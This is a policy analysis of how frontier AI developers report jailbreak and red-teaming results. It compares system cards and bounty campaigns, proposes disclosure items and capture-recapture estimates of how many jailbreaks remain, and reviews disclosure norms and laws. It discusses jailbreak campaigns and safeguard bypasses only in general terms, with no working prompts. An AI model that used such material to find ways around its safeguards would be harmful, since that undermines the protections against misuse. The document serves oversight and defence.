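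The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treated the choice of baseline for added risk as an open question and suggested that companies might benefit from a common approach. One option is to report both the harm a model adds to what other tools make possible now and the harm it adds to a fixed earlier baseline. In the example, the guarded model would add 0.4 successes to the current 6% baseline and 0.8 to the original 2% one. Neither figure includes the four extra successes that other companies' models now make possible, so someone would also have to track the total.

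## What developers disclose about safeguards and tests

Most public evidence about a safeguard comes from the company that built it, usually in a system card. Estimates of the harm a guarded model could add depend on that evidence. To judge a claim such as "testers found no universal jailbreak", a reader needs to know:

- the system tested, meaning the model, the version of the safeguards and the layers that were switched on
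- who the testers were, and what they could see that customers can't
- the effort, in hours of skilled work or computing
- the number of attempts, and roughly how many different ideas they covered
- the rule for counting an attack as a success
- every success, including any the developer has since repaired
- the false positive rate at the same thresholds
- how new attackers fared after the last repair
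- what the developer left out, and why.

Leaving one item out of a disclosure can make very different results look the same. Two developers might both report that they know of no working jailbreak, even though one developer's testers found twelve in 200 hours, all since fixed, and the other's found none in 2,000 hours. The second developer's safeguard is probably much harder to break.

It also matters which safeguard layers the testers faced. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing layers both separately and together. Separate tests show which layer is weak, and combined tests can reveal failures that occur even when each layer works on its own.

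### Applying the list to OpenAI and Anthropic

The table compares three campaigns in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card with the four bounty campaigns in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* on most items from the list. The comparison somewhat favours Anthropic, because a research paper has more room to describe methods than a system card does.

| Item | GPT-5.6: automated search | GPT-5.6: four private organisations | GPT-5.6: UK AISI | Anthropic's four campaigns |
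|---|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | Partly given | Partly given; it changed during testing | Partly given; it changed between rounds | Given |
| Testers and access | Partly given; methods but not access | Partly given; access but not names | Given | Partly given |
| Effort | Given; over 700,000 computing hours | Partly given; over a month | Partly given; "often" within hours | Given; about 1,736 hours for the last system |
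| Attempts | Absent | Absent | Absent | Given |
| Success rule | Given | Partly given; no grading rubrics | Partly given | Given |
| All successes | Partly given; only the best jailbreak | Absent | Partly given; some in every round, but no count | Given |
| False positives | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly given; share of all traffic flagged |
| New attackers after the last repair | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly given; outside experts attacked one of the systems |

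The most serious gap in the GPT-5.6 card is the lack of false positive rates, because OpenAI could have stopped some of the reported jailbreaks simply by blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. OpenAI could probably fill this gap with little extra work by running its harmless biology prompts through the complete system. It already publishes the share of those prompts that the model itself answers without a needless refusal.

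OpenAI could also easily publish the number of jailbreaks the private organisations found. Without it, readers can't tell how many OpenAI repaired.

The GPT-6 Astra card is better on some of these points. OpenAI reports a count of zero for the private organisations' tests. The card would be more informative if it also included a count of near misses, such as attacks that obtained prohibited help but made the model much less capable.

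Astra's card also gives 95% confidence intervals for refusal rates on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The refusal rate for cybersecurity is 91.5%, with an interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. The card does not give the number of prompts, but the width of the intervals suggests roughly 400 in each category. The recall figures for GPT-5.6's monitoring system have no intervals.

OpenAI's most recent card, for GPT-6.2, includes results that reflect badly on the company or conflict with one another. thezvi credits OpenAI with plainly reporting that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. In outside assessments of biological capability, Sequitur Research found large improvements over the previous model, while SecureBio found a mixture of improvements and regressions. These assessments concern what the model can do rather than how well its safeguards work, but reporting each outside tester's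 findings would be useful for safeguard tests too, because readers who see only the developer's summary cannot tell whether the testers agreed.

Google's most detailed public evidence in this area is a research paper, the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues. It reports both missed attacks and false positives for each classifier, so readers can see how much each gain in recall increased false positives. But its main adaptive test allowed only one rewriting attempt per prompt, so it provides little evidence about how long a persistent attacker would need to succeed.

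### Why the date of a result matters

System cards can change after publication. Between 9 and 29 September, OpenAI listed six updates to the Astra card. One corrected health scores affected by a misconfigured evaluation, and another added a warning that finding no failures in OpenAI's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning also applies to jailbreak tests. According to thezvi, OpenAI also softened a statement about AI self-improvement in the GPT-6.2 card on launch day.

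A change log lets readers see such corrections, and the GPT-6.2 card has one too. However, the log records changes to the card, so a developer can change the safeguards without adding an entry. A developer might raise a threshold after complaints about false positives, or add a classifier after a jailbreak report. The recall in the card would then be for an earlier version of the system.

One remedy would be to rerun the same tests every month and publish the results with the date and version of the safeguards. Readers could then see a fall in recall, for example from 95% to 85%, even if the developer had released no new model. The test cases would have to stay secret, since a developer that trained on them could raise its score without improving the safeguard on other cases.

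### The case for withholding details

Some details directly help attackers. UK AISI's testers had inside information, such as OpenAI's exact policy wording, and publishing it would give everyone part of the testers' advantage.

Developers also need time to fix a jailbreak, as they did with Fable 5, and a published one can do harm until then. Close variations may still work after the fix, so the original method can remain useful to attackers as a starting point.

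Describing a threat can itself be dangerous. OpenAI developed four scenarios for new kinds of biological threat that future models might make possible, but has not published them because of the information they contain. If a developer publicly explained exactly which steps its safeguards must block, an attacker could also learn which steps matter most.

Full disclosure can put the public at risk, and it can also make the companies that test most look bad. OpenAI's admission that UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round looks worse than silence from a competitor that never invited the institute to test its models. A company that expects readers to compare raw jailbreak counts has a reason to commission fewer or easier tests.

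### The case for publishing results

These arguments apply much more to some items on the list than to others. An attacker learns very little from the number of hours or attempts, or from the false positive rate. Even a count of successful jailbreaks doesn't show how to produce one, though it might encourage people to keep trying. A developer can therefore keep its methods and policy wording secret and still publish most of what readers need to judge its claims.

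Without these figures, outsiders cannot check whether a safeguard has improved or compare one company with another. They also cannot tell whether a developer's repairs are running out of things to fix. Counts from separate teams could help answer that question, using a method that ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations:

estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

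For instance, if team A finds ten jailbreaks and team B finds eight, four of which team A also found, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Together the teams have found 14 different jailbreaks, so about six remain. If both teams had found seven of the same jailbreaks, the estimate would be about 11, and they would probably have found nearly all of them.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find. Real teams tend to find the easy ones first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Someone would also have to decide when two attacks count as the same jailbreak. But the method needs only three numbers, none of which would help an attacker. OpenAI had reports from four private organisations and UK AISI on GPT-5.6, so it may already have the data for a rough estimate.

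A company may also withhold details to avoid embarrassment or protect itself from competition. Outsiders can't easily distinguish these motives from concern for safety, particularly if the company doesn't explain what it left out. A statement such as "we withheld the prompts because variations still work" would help, since an outside reviewer with access to the full report could check it.

### Partial disclosure

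Developers can give sensitive material to a few people able to judge it. OpenAI shared its four biological scenarios with selected outside organisations, whose input helped it write six test tasks. Red-teamers then attempted the tasks, and OpenAI reports that its safeguards had an "early" recall of 93.5% on their key prompts.

This protects the scenarios, but the public result is hard to interpret. The 93.5% could mean 29 prompts out of 31 or 935 out of 1,000, and OpenAI does not explain how it chose the key prompts. OpenAI could publish the number of prompts and the false positive rate without revealing anything about the threats.

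Governments can also receive confidential reports. Officials may be able to require further tests, and they can compare reports that companies would not share with one another. Everyone else still has to trust the officials' conclusions, as they did with the government's unpublished tests of Fable 5's new safeguards.

The GPT-5.6 card gives UK AISI's conclusions in OpenAI's words. A summary written by the testers would tell readers more. The developer could check it for dangerous details but would have no say over the conclusions. Separating such reports from product launches may also help, because a tester with a regular reporting date would be under less pressure to finish before a release. OpenAI already describes the institute's red-teaming of its biological safeguards, which began in May 2025, as a continuing collaboration rather than a test of one model.

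Another option is to publish an attack's details only once it no longer works on any major developer's models. Researchers could then study how the attack worked and check how serious it had been. Someone would have to keep testing the attack, since a model update could make it work again. If the attack is never fully fixed, the details might stay secret for years, so the developer should still publish its severity and discovery date immediately.

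Developers could also write a full safety case for internal reviewers and a shortened one for the public. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or deployment. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Internal reviewers can examine details that would be unsafe to publish, but they belong to the organisation whose product they are judging. A public version that kept the argument and the main figures would let outsiders look for gaps in the reasoning.

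### How people report jailbreaks

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that security researchers can use it to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks for review. The programme complements Anthropic's continuing bounty, whose questions cover only biological threats.

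In a bounty with set questions, the developer decides which harms count and can compare campaigns. An open reporting programme can reveal harms the developer did not think to ask about, but it produces poorer statistics. Nobody knows how many people tried and gave up, so a fall in reports could mean that safeguards have improved or that researchers have lost interest.

Developers need to reproduce a jailbreak before they can repair it, so OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit the full record of an attack. A written description may be inadequate because the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time and the developer tries it 20 times, there is a 36% chance that every try fails and the developer wrongly dismisses the report. With 60 tries, the chance is under 5%. A good report therefore includes the successful attempt and the total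 number of attempts.

### What carries over from software security

Software companies and security researchers have developed norms for handling flaws, usually called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, the company repairs it, and the finder publishes the details. A deadline discourages the company from delaying. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days. Many flaws also receive a number in a public catalogue called CVE, so users can check whether their software is affected.

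Private reporting and deadlines make sense for jailbreaks too. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can update the safeguards for everyone at once, whereas users of ordinary software may take months to install a fix. This advantage disappears for models that people can download.

It is harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed than when a software flaw has. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by correcting a few lines of code, and can then explain why the attack no longer works. A new classifier usually makes a jailbreak less likely to succeed, but doesn't remove the model's underlying ability. Anthropic's classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time, but there is no obvious block rate at which the details become safe to publish.

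The deadline should therefore depend on a test agreed in advance. For example, the finder could wait to publish until the technique and 50 variations all succeed less than 1% of the time, or until 90 days have passed. If the repair still fails after 90 days, the finder could publish the severity and a general description but leave out the working prompts. This would keep some pressure on the developer without giving attackers the method. The agreed test would also let someone else check the claim of a repair.

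A jailbreak can affect several companies at once, like a flaw in a software component that many products share. If one developer repairs it in five days and another needs 60, publishing on the sixth day exposes the second developer's users. To prevent this, the finder or a trusted intermediary would have to warn all the affected developers and agree with them on a single publication date. The Frontier Model Forum lists reporting and early-warning systems among the measures that developers can support. Poireault reports that the draft severity framework Anthropic wrote with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners also covers how developers should respond.

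Researchers also need protection from account suspension when they test safeguards. OpenAI can suspend accounts for repeated attempts to obtain prohibited help, and these attempts look the same whether they come from a criminal or a researcher. Software companies often handle a similar problem by promising not to take action against people who follow published testing rules. An AI developer could do the same, but it would need to register testers in advance so that criminals could not claim to be testers after getting caught.

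### Voluntary standards and legal duties

Much of the guidance most directly about safeguards is voluntary. The UK institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. Developers who follow them state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan further checks after release, and justify the overall conclusion. These steps cover much of the list, but developers choose whether to follow the principles and who sees the results.

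FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, released with its leaderboard in July 2026, is narrower and easier to check. It sets out publicly known attacks that a frontier model should withstand. Version 1.0 leaves out the more resource-intensive attacks that adapt to a model's answers, so failing it is strong evidence of a weak safeguard, but passing it shows only that the model meets a low standard. FAR.AI publishes results whether or not the developer agrees to take part.

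Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which is also voluntary and carries no legal penalty for companies that ignore it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check unpublished jailbreak results.

The legal duties in the table are more general. The table describes the state laws as their governors signed them.

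| Measure | Status | What it requires on safeguards or testing | From | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Adversarial testing, with records, for the most capable general-purpose models; steps to assess and reduce serious risks | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | The EU's AI Office, in confidence |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Safeguards that withstand attack, outside evaluation in most cases, and a report on each model | August 2025 | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary |
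| California's SB 53 | Law | A published safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | January 2026 | The public, with redactions; the state receives incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | Published safety protocols, and incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | The public and a state office |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring red-teaming, because companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must carry out and document adversarial testing. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law does not set a minimum recall or a maximum attack success rate.

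The Code of Practice gives companies a more detailed way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act but can show this another way. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model that covers its safeguards and their limitations. The office may therefore know much more about a safeguard than the developer publishes in its system card.

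SB 53 relies more on publication. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train frontier models must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security, but they must keep the complete version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. This is the closest US law comes to the last item on the list.

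The California law does not require companies to count jailbreaks or publish a false positive rate. A jailbreak that researchers found before anyone used it would not normally qualify as a "critical safety incident", because that category mostly covers events that have already caused harm. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have triggered a report. Companies have 15 days to report a qualifying incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

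SB 53 prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer could be penalised for inventing a test result, but it can still choose a favourable definition of success or leave out the number of attempts, unless the omission makes the whole statement misleading. A standard list of what to report would make these choices easier to notice.
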